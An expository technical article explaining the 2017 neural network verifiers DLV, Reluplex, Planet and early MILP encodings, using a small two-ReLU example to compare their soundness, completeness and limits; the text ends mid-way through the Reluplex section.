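# The Exact Neural Network Verifiers of 2017: Reluplex, Planet, DLV and the First MILP Encodings

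## The question the 2017 verifiers tried to answer

A neural network verifier is a program that takes a trained neural network and a requirement on its behaviour, and tries to prove that the network meets the requirement on every input in some region. When the requirement fails, a good verifier produces an input that violates it. Testing cannot prove that the requirement holds, because a region of real-valued inputs contains infinitely many points and a test checks only some of them. This limitation became pressing once researchers found that tiny changes to an image, often too small for a person to see, can change the class a network assigns to it. They call such altered inputs adversarial examples. Several defences against them looked successful until somebody devised a new attack, whereas a proof would cover every attack within the stated region, including unknown ones.

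Between October 2016 and December 2017, eight research groups published methods for getting such proofs, or closely related exact answers, about much the same type of network. They started from different questions. At Oxford, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) built the tool DLV, described in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, to find out whether changes that a person would ignore, such as scratches or a shifted camera angle, could alter the class of a given image. At Stanford, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wanted guarantees for a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, for instance that it never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is near and on a collision course. Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017), in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, computed how large a disturbance a classifier tolerates across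 all the inputs that it classifies with confidence. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, built Planet, a solver for any requirement that linear inequalities can express. Planet relies on a SAT solver, a search program for Boolean formulas.

Cheng's group and the four that followed used mixed-integer linear programs (MILPs). A MILP is a system of linear inequalities, usually with an objective to optimise, in which some variables must be whole numbers. *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks* (Lomuscio and Maganti, 2017) checks whether a network can ever produce a given output, such as one that represents a bug. *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2017) computes the full range of values an output can take. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer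 Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) measures the distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example. *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs* (Fischetti and Jo, 2017) looks for the smallest change that makes a network misread a handwritten digit. Fischetti and Jo's stated interest was in fooling and visualising networks, but proving that a change is the smallest also proves that no smaller change has the same effect.

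| Tool or authors | Institution | First public | Method in a phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLV, Huang and colleagues | University of Oxford | October 2016 | Layer-by-layer search of a discretised region |
| Reluplex, Katz and colleagues | Stanford University | February 2017 | Simplex method extended to ReLU constraints |
| Cheng and colleagues | fortiss, Munich | May 2017 | MILP for the largest tolerated disturbance |
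| Planet, Ehlers | University of Bremen and DFKI | May 2017 | SAT search guided by a linear approximation |
| Lomuscio and Maganti | Imperial College London | June 2017 | MILP for reachability of an output |
| Sherlock, Dutta and colleagues | University of Colorado and SRI | September 2017 | Gradient-based local search alternating with MILP |
| Tjeng and colleagues | MIT | November 2017 | MILP with separate lower and upper bounds per node |
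| Fischetti and Jo | Padova and Montreal | December 2017 | MILP with tight bounds computed in advance |

### Networks, phases and queries

A feed-forward network is a sequence of layers with no loops. Numbers enter at the input layer. Each node in a later layer takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result, c, through an activation function. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the activation function max(0, c). Output nodes usually omit the ReLU and output c unchanged. A classifier has one output node for each class, and its answer is normally the class whose node has the highest value.

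A ReLU has two phases: active, when c ≥ 0 and it outputs c, and inactive, when c ≤ 0 and it outputs 0. At c = 0 both phases give the same output, so either can be used. Each phase is a straight line, and verification is hard because of the bend where the lines meet. A network of ReLUs is therefore piecewise linear. Its input region divides into polyhedra (pieces with flat sides), and on each piece the output is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

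Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) describe the general problem in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*. Given a network f, a bounded input region C and a property P, the task is to prove that P(f(x)) holds for every x in C. The methods they compared all search for a counterexample, so from here on a verification query means a network together with constraints on its inputs and outputs. The query is satisfiable if some input meets all the constraints, and unsatisfiable otherwise. The constraints normally describe a violation of the property, so an unsatisfiable result means that the property is proved.

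The most common property is local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input if it assigns the same class to every input within a chosen distance δ. Katz and colleagues measured distance by the largest change to any single coordinate, so the neighbourhood is a box, which a pair of linear inequalities per coordinate describes exactly. A violation occurs if any other class scores higher than the original one, so the condition is an "or" over the other classes. For a network that classifies ten digits, this gives nine queries, one for each wrong digit, and the network is robust only if all nine are unsatisfiable. Ehlers, and Bunel and colleagues, point out that the "or" can instead be built into a few extra nodes at the end of the network, so that one query is enough.

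Questions about sizes and ranges can also be answered with a series of yes-or-no queries. Suppose the largest value of an output is known to lie between 0 and 8. The first query checks whether the output can reach 4. If it can, the maximum lies between 4 and 8, and the next query checks 6; otherwise, the next query checks 2. Each answer halves the interval. The same binary search can narrow down the largest δ for which a network is robust at a given point. MILP solvers can also optimise such quantities directly, which helps to explain why the groups that used them tended to phrase their problems as optimisation.

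### A network small enough to check by hand

The methods are easier to compare on one example. Let

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), for x in [−1, 1].

This is a network with one input, two ReLUs and one output. The sums entering the two ReLUs are c₁ = x and c₂ = x − 0.5. Two ReLUs with two phases each make four combinations:

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Inputs that produce these phases | f(x) there |
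|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | 0 |
| active | inactive | 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 | x |
| active | active | 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 1 − x |
| inactive | active | none | none |

The graph is flat at zero, then rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and falls back to zero at x = 1, so the true range is [0, 0.5]. The last combination is impossible because it requires both x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0.5.

Interval arithmetic bounds f without looking at the cases, and it takes less computation than any other way of doing so. Several of the MILP groups used it as a first step. It computes lower and upper limits one layer at a time. A term w·v, where v lies between l and u, adds the smaller of w·l and w·u to the lower limit of the sum and the larger to the upper limit. Here c₁ lies in [−1, 1], so the first ReLU outputs something in [0, 1]. The sum c₂ lies in [−1.5, 0.5], so the second outputs something in [0, 0.5]. The upper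 limit for f is then 1 − 2·0 = 1, and the lower limit is 0 − 2·0.5 = −1.

Both limits are correct, but neither is tight. The limit of 1 combines the first ReLU's highest output, which needs x = 1, with the second ReLU's lowest, which needs x ≤ 0.5, and no single input meets both conditions. Interval arithmetic does not account for the two nodes sharing an input, and in a deep network the resulting imprecision compounds from layer to layer.

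Three queries about this network will serve for the rest of the comparison:

- Can f reach 0.6? No. The maximum is 0.5, although interval arithmetic cannot rule it out.
- Can f reach 0.4? Yes, for x in [0.4, 0.6].
- Can f reach 0.45? Yes, but only for x in [0.45, 0.55].

The third exposes methods that check only a finite set of points. Someone who tests f at −1, −0.8, −0.6 and so on up to 1 will see no value above 0.4 and may wrongly conclude that f cannot reach 0.45.

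### Fixed phases leave a linear program

A linear program (LP) is the problem of satisfying a set of linear inequalities over real variables, usually while maximizing or minimizing a linear expression. LPs are easy by the standards of this subject. Polynomial-time algorithms exist, and the older simplex method is often faster in practice, although it takes exponential time in the worst case.

A ReLU network is not a linear program, because max(0, c) is not linear, but each ReLU becomes linear once its phase is fixed. An active ReLU satisfies output = c and c ≥ 0, and an inactive one satisfies output = 0 and c ≤ 0. Fixing the phase of every ReLU and adding the linear constraints on the inputs and outputs therefore gives an ordinary LP. Once the first layer's phases are fixed, its outputs are linear in the input, so the sums entering the second layer are too, and the same argument applies to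 each later layer. Dutta and colleagues used this argument to show that the inputs sharing one pattern of phases form a polyhedron, on which the network's slope is constant. Their local search climbs inside one such polyhedron at a time.

Solving the four LPs answers the query "can f reach 0.6?" With both ReLUs inactive, f is 0, which is below 0.6. With only the first active, f = x, so the query requires x ≥ 0.6, but these phases require x ≤ 0.5. With both active, f = 1 − x, so the query requires x ≤ 0.4, but these phases require x ≥ 0.5. No input makes only the second ReLU active. All four LPs are infeasible, and every input belongs to at least one of the four cases, so f never reaches 0.6. For the 0.4 query, the second case is feasible at, for example, x = 0.45. That input is enough to prove that f can reach 0.4, and anyone can check it by running the network.

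This procedure works for any ReLU network, but it is impractical for large ones. Each additional ReLU doubles the number of phase combinations, so a network with n ReLUs can require up to 2ⁿ linear programs. Each of the collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified has 300 ReLUs, and 2³⁰⁰ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. They reported that general-purpose solvers run into this growth in practice, and they proved the verification problem NP-complete, so no method is likely to be fast on every network.

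The count is an upper limit, though, and often a very loose one. Many combinations are impossible, like the fourth row of the table. In a network with one input and a single layer of n ReLUs, the bends cut the input line into at most n + 1 pieces, far fewer than 2ⁿ. Other combinations are possible but irrelevant to the query. If the input region is small, many ReLUs may also keep one phase throughout it and need no case split. For example, if x lies in [0.6, 1], interval arithmetic shows that both ReLUs in f are active, so one LP decides any query. A practical verifier has to discard large groups of combinations without checking each one.

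### What SAT and SMT solvers contribute

Discarding combinations efficiently was already a familiar problem in SAT solving. A SAT solver takes a Boolean formula, whose variables are each true or false, and looks for values that make the whole formula true. It sets variables one at a time. When the choices so far leave only one way to satisfy some part of the formula, the solver makes that choice immediately (unit propagation). When it reaches a contradiction, it backtracks. Modern solvers also record a new condition, called a learned clause, that stops the search from running into the same contradiction again.

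Boolean variables alone cannot express that x − 0.5 is positive. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver therefore combines a SAT solver with a solver for another kind of constraint, here linear arithmetic over the real numbers. The SAT solver picks candidate phases, and the arithmetic solver checks whether any real-valued input is consistent with them.

On the 0.6 query, the SAT part might first set the first ReLU to inactive and leave the second open. The first output is then 0, and the second is at least 0 in either phase. Since f subtracts twice the second output, f cannot exceed 0. The solver can therefore discard two combinations with one check and record that the first ReLU must be active. It then checks the second ReLU as inactive and as active, finds a contradiction each time, and reports "unsatisfiable" after three checks instead of four. The saving is trivial here, but in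 a network with 300 ReLUs, a contradiction found after the first ten choices removes 2²⁹⁰ combinations.

In practice, a partial choice of phases often constrains the output too little to yield a contradiction, and Ehlers notes that ordinary SMT solvers end up trying a great many phase combinations on these problems. In a MILP encoding, a variable that must be 0 or 1 represents the phase of each ReLU, so MILP solvers face the same choices and also depend on ruling out partial ones early.

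### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if it never reports that a false property is proved. It is complete, or exact, if it is sound and, given enough time, settles every query with a proof or a counterexample.

Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete. Its bound f ≤ 1 proves that f cannot reach 1.2, but it cannot settle whether f can reach 0.6, which is below that bound and above the true maximum. Tjeng and colleagues describe incomplete verifiers in the same way, as methods that use a set containing every output the network can produce and possibly some it cannot, and so cannot certify some robust inputs. Solving all 2ⁿ linear programs is complete. Testing at sample points is not even sound if one treats the absence of a counterexample as a proof, as the 0.45 query shows.

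A complete verifier is guaranteed to answer every query only if it has enough time. Under a time limit it also leaves queries open, but unlike an incomplete verifier, it can answer more of them if the limit is raised. The label "exact" also fits some of the eight methods better than others. Tjeng and colleagues list Reluplex, Planet and the other MILP papers as complete but class DLV as incomplete, because it discretises the space it searches. Huang and colleagues claim that DLV is complete under an extra assumption about the steps between the discrete points, so DLV counts as exact only if that assumption holds.

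### What earlier verifiers could handle

Before this period, only tiny networks could be verified. Bunel and colleagues credit the first method to Zakrzewski, who in 2001 handled simple networks with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output). Pulina and Tacchella later worked with smooth activation functions. They replaced each curve with a piecewise linear approximation, gave the result to an SMT solver, and refined the approximation whenever the solver returned a counterexample that did not hold for the real network. Accounts differ on the size of the networks they verified. Ehlers gives 6 nodes, citing their 2010 paper, while Katz and colleagues give at most 20 hidden nodes, citing a 2012 follow-up, so the two figures probably describe different experiments. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) puts the earlier limit of SMT solvers at fewer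 than ten neurons. By Ehlers's account, Scheibler and colleagues, who studied a controller for an inverted pendulum, found 26 nodes already challenging, even with a solver they had extended for the purpose. Bastani and colleagues took another approach in 2016. As Katz and colleagues describe it, they searched for adversarial examples with a linear program, and avoided the case split by staying in a neighbourhood so small that every ReLU keeps its phase. This makes the search faster but covers fewer inputs. Suppose f must stay at or above 0.4 for all x in [0.45, 0.7]. A linear program that keeps the phases found at x = 0.45 covers the inputs up to 0.5, where the requirement holds, and misses the violation that begins just past x = 0.6.

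## DLV: searching a discretised region layer by layer

The solvers sketched so far split a query by the phases of its ReLUs. DLV instead picks a finite set of points in a region around one image, runs the network on each and compares the classes. It uses a solver only for supporting steps, such as choosing the regions and finding an image that corresponds to a given point inside the network. DLV therefore doesn't need piecewise linear activation functions, and Huang and colleagues could try it on a network with 138 million parameters. However, they need a reason to believe that the class stays the same between the points, and most of their theory is about when that belief is justified.

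### Regions, manipulations and ladders

The search concerns one image x and one layer k. The activation of x at layer k is the list of values that the layer's nodes take when the network runs on x. Layer 0 is the image itself. Huang and colleagues assume a region ηₖ around this activation, containing activations so similar that a human observer would want them all to receive the same class. They admit that nobody can define such a region precisely, and their tool uses a box in which each of a selected set of nodes may rise or fall by up to a fixed amount. The network is safe for x and ηₖ if every activation in the region leads to the same class at the output. For a box around the image itself, this property is local robustness.

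A manipulation is a step from one activation to another that represents a small change to the image. DLV's manipulations add a fixed span to some of the selected nodes, subtract it from others and leave the rest unchanged. The start and end of each step are opposite corners of a smaller box. A set of manipulations is valid at a point if their boxes together surround the point, so that the search covers every direction.

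Repeated steps form a ladder, which starts at the activation of x, reaches each further rung by a valid manipulation, and ends where the next step would leave the region. Since several steps are possible from every rung, the ladders branch into a tree. The definition of safety requires the tree to contain every possible branch and its boxes to fill all of ηₖ. If the class never changes between neighbouring rungs on any ladder, the region has 0-variation, and Huang and colleagues call the network safe with respect to the manipulations. They describe most earlier attacks as following a single ladder, so a failed attack leaves most of the region unexplored.

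### What a search without class changes proves

Two theorems connect the ladders to the continuous region. By Theorem 1, a class change on any ladder shows that the region is unsafe, whatever manipulations one chooses. By Theorem 2, if no ladder shows a class change and the manipulations are minimal, then the whole region is safe, including the points between the rungs. A manipulation is minimal if no smaller step along the way reaches a point whose class differs from the class at both ends, so it is enough to check the two ends.

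The small network from the previous section shows why this condition matters. Let its class be "low" when f(x) is below 0.45 and "high" otherwise, and let the search start at x = 0 in the region [−1, 1]. With steps of 0.4, the search tests the points −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8, where f is 0, 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.2.

| Step | Highest f at a tested point | Outcome of the search |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4, at x = 0.4 | no class change, violation missed |
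| 0.2 | 0.4, at x = 0.4 and x = 0.6 | no class change, violation missed |
| 0.1 | 0.5, at x = 0.5 | class change found |

The steps from 0.4 to 0.8 and from 0.4 to 0.6 are not minimal, because both ends of each step are "low" but the step passes over x = 0.5, where the class is "high". Steps of 0.1 are small enough, because the inputs that violate the requirement fill the interval [0.45, 0.55], and a grid with a spacing of 0.1 always has a point in an interval of that width. But showing this requires knowing the location and width of the violation, which the search was supposed to discover. With a threshold of 0.49, the interval shrinks to [0.49, 0.51], and a search that starts at x = 0.05 and moves in steps of 0.1 misses it.

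Huang and colleagues acknowledge that computing minimal manipulations is not practical, and that for a large deep network even deciding whether a given set is minimal is usually intractable. They instead offer a way to make the steps finer as the analysis moves through the network. In a discrete space, this refinement can go no further than the unit step.

### From one layer to the next

DLV can begin its search at any layer. At each layer it chooses a region and a set of manipulations, then looks for a class change. If it finds one, it reports an adversarial example. Otherwise it reports that the network is safe for this region and these manipulations, and continues to the next layer, until it reaches a chosen layer or runs out of time. Huang and colleagues justify searching deeper layers by the common view that deep networks gradually transform images until a linear classifier can separate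 the classes.

Neighbouring layers must satisfy two conditions. The region at layer k, mapped back by one layer, must cover the region at layer k − 1. Each manipulation at layer k − 1, carried forward through the network, must also be the result of some sequence of manipulations at layer k. Theorem 3 states that, under the second condition, safety with respect to the manipulations at layer k implies safety with respect to those at layer k − 1.

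In their first experiment, a coarse search of the input region missed a class change that a search of the first hidden layer then found. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 20 ReLUs each to decide whether a point in the plane lies above or below a curve. They took a region extending one unit in each direction around the point (3.59, 1.11) and tested the centre and its eight neighbours at unit steps. The region contains class changes, but all nine points have the same class, so the network counts as safe with respect to these manipulations. The tool then moved to the first hidden layer, selected two of its 20 nodes and let them vary by about 3.6 and 3.5. When mapped back to the plane, one of the new points lay on the other side of the curve. If the second search had also missed the class change, the tool would have reported safety at both layers.

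DLV uses the SMT solver Z3 for three tasks. First, Z3 checks whether the new region covers the old one, and DLV enlarges the new region until it does. Second, Z3 checks that for every activation in the old region and every manipulation there, a suitable sequence of manipulations exists in the new layer. This formula needs both universal and existential quantifiers over linear arithmetic. Third, when the layers are piecewise linear, Z3 helps find an input that produces a given hidden activation. For sigmoid layers, DLV applies the inverse function directly. DLV then runs the network on that input to get its class.

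Mapping back to an input matters because some hidden activations correspond to no input. In the small network, let h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(x − 0.5), so that f = h₁ − 2h₂. A search in the hidden layer can step from (0, 0) to (1, 0), where f would be 1. No input produces (1, 0), the same combination that led interval arithmetic to a loose upper limit. Kwiatkowska (2018), in the conference talk *Safety verification for deep neural networks*, warns that adversarial examples found in a hidden layer can therefore be spurious and must be checked at the input layer. If the search starts in a hidden layer and nobody has specified a region of images, Huang and colleagues accept any image that produces the hidden activation and receives a different class. The misclassification is then real if the altered image still shows the same object, but the box in the hidden layer doesn't explicitly limit how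 much the pixels have changed.

In practice the tool also relaxes the link between manipulations, because exact refinement led to very small spans and an unacceptable amount of computation. Huang and colleagues introduced a precision ε. An old manipulation that is carried forward may end anywhere in the box between two neighbouring new rungs that are at most ε apart, instead of exactly on a rung.

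Theorem 3 fails under the relaxed condition, so a safe result in a deeper layer no longer implies safety in the layer before. Suppose, in one dimension, that an old manipulation ends at x = 0.5, where f is 0.5. Let two neighbouring rungs of the new search lie at 0.42 and 0.56, and let ε be 0.2. The old endpoint lies between them, so the relaxed condition holds. But f is 0.42 at one rung and 0.44 at the other, both below the threshold of 0.45, so the new search misses a violation that the old manipulation hits. For all the image networks, Huang and colleagues set ε to 1.0, as large as the span by which they moved each selected node in the starting layer.

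### Searching one feature at a time

Even a single hidden layer of an image classifier has too many nodes for an exhaustive search. DLV therefore first selects the nodes whose values are furthest from the layer's average, up to a limit the user sets. Huang and colleagues reason that extreme values carry more explicit knowledge, so changing them is more likely to change the class. They tried other criteria, including derivatives across several layers, and found them less effective.

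The tool then divides the selected nodes into disjoint groups, called features, and searches each group while holding all other nodes fixed. If the groups contain d₁, …, dₘ nodes, this replaces one search of size O(2^(d₁+…+dₘ)) with m searches of sizes O(2^d₁), …, O(2^dₘ). In the experiment on handwritten digits, the tool selected up to 150 nodes and put five in each feature. With 150 nodes and two options per node, as in the formula, the full search has 2¹⁵⁰ combinations, about 10⁴⁵, and the 30 small searches have 960 in total.

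This saving is valid only if the features are independent, meaning that no class change depends on a particular combination of them. Huang and colleagues think this assumption is reasonable for high-dimensional image networks, where a dog's eyes and ears, for example, are separate features. They expect features to become more explicit in deeper layers because the network becomes more linear there. But the assumption can fail even in a linear network. Suppose two features can each add at most 1 to the score of a wrong class, and that class wins once the total reaches 1.5. Neither feature can change the class alone, but together they can. The tool also forms its groups by ranking node values, so they may not match features such as eyes and ears.

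### Experiments on images

Huang and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. They used four image datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and large photographs in 1,000 classes (ImageNet). The table lists their settings and examples of class changes from the paper and Kwiatkowska's talk.

| Images | Starting layer | Limit on nodes manipulated | A class change that they show |
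|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 150 | an 8 becomes a 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 500 | a ship becomes a truck |
| GTSRB | 1 | 1,000 | a stop sign becomes a 30 speed limit |
| ImageNet | 2 | 20,000 | a boxer becomes a Rhodesian ridgeback |

The MNIST network has 12 layers, 600,810 parameters and an accuracy above 99%. For most digits, DLV found a class change by altering at most 100 of the first layer's 21,632 dimensions, and for some it needed fewer than 30. Finding an adversarial example took up to several minutes. On CIFAR-10, with a network of 1,250,858 parameters, it took between a few seconds and 20 minutes. Huang and colleagues also raised the number of manipulated nodes for one picture of a ship from 25 to 145 in steps of 20. The network classified the picture correctly until the last setting, when it labelled the ship a truck. The researchers note that people can recognise the modifications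 in their CIFAR-10 examples, whereas adversarial examples are best known for invisible changes.

The ImageNet experiments used VGG16, a 16-layer network with 138,357,544 parameters. DLV changed the class of one street sign image to "birdhouse" by altering 6,346 values in the second layer, about 0.2% of that layer's total. For another street sign image, it found no class change with 20,000 values altered.

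Most of these results are counterexamples, which need no exhaustive search. The invited version of the paper, presented at the 2017 Computer Aided Verification conference, lets the user choose between following a single path and Monte Carlo tree search, which samples many paths and favours the promising ones. Its additional examples for CIFAR-10, traffic signs and ImageNet all came from single paths. Following a single path can find an adversarial example, but it leaves nearly all of the tree unexplored, so failing to find one does very little to show that none exists.

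The claims of safety need more scrutiny. In the paper's most thorough check, on MNIST with up to 40 dimensional changes in the first layer, the tool reported safety at every layer of the network. But 40 nodes with three possible values each (one span down, unchanged, one span up) have about 10¹⁹ combinations, which would take almost 400 years to test at a billion per second. The result must therefore depend on the division into features and on those features being independent. For the ImageNet street sign that the tool reported safe, the 20,000 selected nodes are about 0.6% of the layer, and the search in that layer held the other 99.4% fixed. Huang and colleagues conclude that verification is exponential in the number of features and requires too much computation to be practical for larger images.

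They also compared DLV with two attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the best change for a linear approximation of the network's cost function. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) uses partial derivatives to choose which input values to alter. In Kwiatkowska's summary, FGSM was the fastest per image. When the methods succeeded on about 98% of images, JSMA needed the smallest changes on average, followed by DLV and then FGSM. She also reports that DLV could find examples closer to the original than JSMA at comparable performance, presumably under other settings. These results make DLV a competitive attack, but they don't test its guarantee, because FGSM and JSMA only look for adversarial examples and can't show that none exist.

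### The gap between the points

In the Reluplex paper, Katz and colleagues credited DLV with generality, since it is not tied to one activation function. But they objected that when DLV finds no adversarial example, the conclusion holds only if the finite sets of points correctly represent the infinite regions they come from. Reluplex, by contrast, could guarantee "no irregularities hiding between the discrete points". A later survey, *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), similarly says that discretisation risks missing violations unless the points capture everything important about the set of possible outputs. In the terms used here, a DLV search whose steps have not been shown to be minimal is not sound, so it cannot be complete either.

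Huang and colleagues answer that images are already discrete. A pixel in an ordinary colour image has three values, each a whole number from 0 to 255, so no image lies between a brightness of 100 and one of 101. At the input layer, a search that moves every pixel in unit steps would therefore be exact for every image that a file can store. Huang and colleagues rightly call such a search impractical. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and letting each one stay the same, rise or fall by a single level already gives 3⁷⁸⁴ images, about 10³⁷⁴.

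The argument from pixels doesn't carry over to hidden layers, where the values are real numbers. A finite set of images produces a finite set of hidden activations, but these need not lie on a grid with a spacing of 1.0. In the MNIST network, 784 pixels determine the 21,632 values of the first layer, so most points in that larger space correspond to no image, and the activations of real images fall between the grid points. All four image experiments began in the first or second layer. Only the experiment with points in the plane began at the input, and its coordinates are real numbers too. The argument therefore supports none of the searches that Huang and colleagues report, though in principle they could have run one that it does support.

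Kwiatkowska describes DLV's computation as exact, in contrast to methods that approximate the activation functions. Floating-point error aside, this is fair for each point DLV tests, since it runs the real network on that point, but not for the space between points.

The Oxford group's later work filled this gap by using a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. As Kwiatkowska explains, if the grid is fine enough for that limit and the search finds no adversarial example on it, then none exists in the region. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) uses the constant to compute upper and lower bounds on the largest safe distance around an image, and both bounds improve as the search continues. In the small network, the slope of f never exceeds 1 in either direction. Steps of 0.2 put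 every x in [−1, 1] within 0.1 of a tested point, and the highest tested value is 0.4, so f can be at most 0.5. This proves that f cannot reach 0.6, but it does not settle whether f can reach 0.45, where DLV with the same steps would have reported safety. The result also depends on how tight the constant is. If the slope were known only to be at most 2, the same points would give a limit of 0.6, and ruling out 0.6 would require a finer grid.

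## Reluplex: repairing ReLU violations inside the simplex method

Katz and colleagues made Reluplex, short for "ReLU with simplex", public on 3 February 2017. It treats the input as an unknown real number and solves for it, which avoids having to justify conclusions about the space between chosen points, as DLV must. The simplex method decides whether a set of linear constraints has a solution. Reluplex adds a few rules for ReLUs, so the solver can often find a solution, or show that none exists, without trying both phases of every node.

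### Simplex as a search for a feasible point

Reluplex uses only the first stage of the simplex method, which looks for any values that satisfy the constraints, and omits the optimisation stage. The solver stores a current value, a lower bound and an upper bound for each variable, where the bounds may be infinite. It also stores a set of equations, called the tableau, that expresses some of the variables, called basic, in terms of the others, called non-basic. The current values always satisfy the equations but may violate the bounds, and the solver tries to remove these violations.

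It does so with two operations. An update changes the value of a non-basic variable and recalculates every basic variable that depends on it. A pivot swaps a basic variable with a non-basic one by solving the basic variable's equation for the non-basic variable and substituting the result into the others. Pivoting rewrites the equations without changing their solutions.

If a non-basic variable is out of bounds, an update moves it back. A basic variable cannot be changed directly, so the solver finds a non-basic variable in its equation that can move in a helpful direction, pivots the two, and then updates. This may push another variable out of bounds, which the solver then has to fix. If no variable in the equation can move in a helpful direction, the solver reports that the constraints are unsatisfiable. For example, suppose y = h₁ − 2h₂ must reach 0.4, but h₁ is at its upper bound of 0.3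 and h₂ is at its lower bound of 0. Then y cannot exceed 0.3. Known rules for choosing which variables to swap guarantee that the search ends.

### Two variables for each ReLU

Katz and colleagues represent each ReLU by two variables. The backward-facing variable c is the weighted sum entering the node, and the forward-facing variable h is the node's output. For the running example, with y as the output of the network, the tableau is

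c₁ = x, c₂ = x − 0.5, y = h₁ − 2h₂,

with −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, h₁ ≥ 0 and h₂ ≥ 0. (The original method uses extra variables to hold constants such as 0.5, but leaving them out doesn't affect the argument.)

No equation connects c₁ to h₁ or c₂ to h₂. The solver keeps a separate list of these pairs and lets them temporarily violate the ReLU relation, just as simplex lets variables temporarily go out of bounds. It repairs these violations with the following rules.

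| Rule | When it applies | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Update-b | h ≠ max(0, c), h ≥ 0 and c is non-basic | sets c equal to h |
| Update-f | h ≠ max(0, c) and h is non-basic | sets h to max(0, c) |
| PivotForRelu | c or h is basic | swaps it with a non-basic variable, so that an update becomes possible |
| ReluSplit | the bounds of c allow both signs | creates two cases, c ≤ 0 and c ≥ 0 |
| ReluSuccess | all bounds hold and all pairs agree | reports "satisfiable" |

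Reluplex keeps the simplex rules for pivots, updates and failure. ReluSuccess replaces the simplex rule that reports success as soon as all the bounds hold.

The ReluSplit rule in the 2017 paper changes only the bound on c, which doesn't force h to equal ReLU(c). For example, c = 0.3 and h = 0.7 satisfy c ≥ 0 but violate the ReLU constraint. To turn a case into an ordinary linear program, the solver also needs h = c in the active case and h = 0 in the inactive one.

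### Finding an input for f ≥ 0.4

Suppose the query is whether f can reach 0.4, which adds the bound y ≥ 0.4. All non-basic variables start at 0. Katz and colleagues corrected all bound violations before repairing the ReLU pairs.

| Step | x | c₁ | h₁ | c₂ | h₂ | y | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.4 |
| Pivot y with h₁, set y to 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | c₁ and h₁ disagree |
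| Pivot c₁ with x, apply Update-b | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | none |

To raise y, the solver can raise h₁ or lower h₂, but h₂ is already at its lower bound, so it raises h₁. Every bound now holds, and plain simplex would stop and report success. But the network could not produce these values, because the first node has an input of 0 and an output of 0.4. PivotForRelu makes c₁ non-basic, and Update-b raises it to 0.4. Since x = c₁, the network's input also rises to 0.4. The sum entering the second node is then −0.1, which is consistent with its output of 0, and the search ends with x = 0.4.

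The solver never split a node into its two phases. The grids with steps of 0.4 and 0.2 failed on the query for 0.45, but the same solver steps settle it by setting y, h₁, c₁ and x to 0.45. Here the solver derives the input from the requirement on the output, so it doesn't matter how narrow the interval of suitable inputs is.

### When repairs go round in circles

After the second step in the table, the solver could instead have repaired the first node by making h₁ non-basic again and applying Update-f, which lowers h₁ to max(0, 0) = 0. But this would return y to 0, below its bound. The solver would then raise y and h₁ to 0.4, find the same ReLU violation, and could repeat the cycle forever.

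Splitting ends such cycles. The solver counted how often it repaired a pair with Update-b or Update-f, or pivoted one of the pair's variables with PivotForRelu. It split the node once the count reached five, a threshold Katz and colleagues found by experiment. In the inactive case of the example, h₁ is 0, so y = −2h₂ cannot be positive and the case has no solution. In the active case, h₁ must equal c₁, and the solver finds the solution x = 0.4.

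The threshold is meant to restrict splitting to the nodes that need repeated repair. The method remains complete because each node can force only a limited number of repairs before it splits, and once every node has a fixed phase, the problem is an ordinary linear program. A threshold of zero would in effect give the exhaustive procedure from the first section. The paper's completeness proof relies on that procedure, because it only has to show that some order of applying the rules always reaches an answer.

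### Ruling out f ≥ 0.6 with bounds alone

An unsatisfiable query is harder for a method based on repairs, because there is no solution to reach. With y ≥ 0.6, the steps above lead to x = c₁ = h₁ = 0.6. The sum entering the second node is then 0.1, but its output is still 0. Update-f raises h₂ to 0.1, and because y = h₁ − 2h₂, h₁ must rise to 0.8 to keep y at 0.6. Repairing the first node again moves x to 0.8. Repairing the second then raises h₂ to 0.3 and h₁ to 1.2. The next repair would put x at 1.2, outside its bounds.

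Bound tightening avoids this chase. Any equation in the tableau limits its basic variable, by the same calculation as in interval arithmetic. Interval arithmetic runs only from input to output, but pivoting can solve an equation for any of its variables, so Reluplex can also use a requirement on the output to limit the nodes before it.

For the 0.6 query, this is enough to settle the matter:

1. The equation h₁ = y + 2h₂, with y ≥ 0.6 and h₂ ≥ 0, gives h₁ ≥ 0.6. A positive output means that the first node is active, so h₁ = c₁ = x and x ≥ 0.6.
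2. Then c₂ = x − 0.5 ≥ 0.1, so the second node is active too, and h₂ = x − 0.5.
3. Substituting both gives y = x − 2(x − 0.5) = 1 − x, which is at most 0.4.

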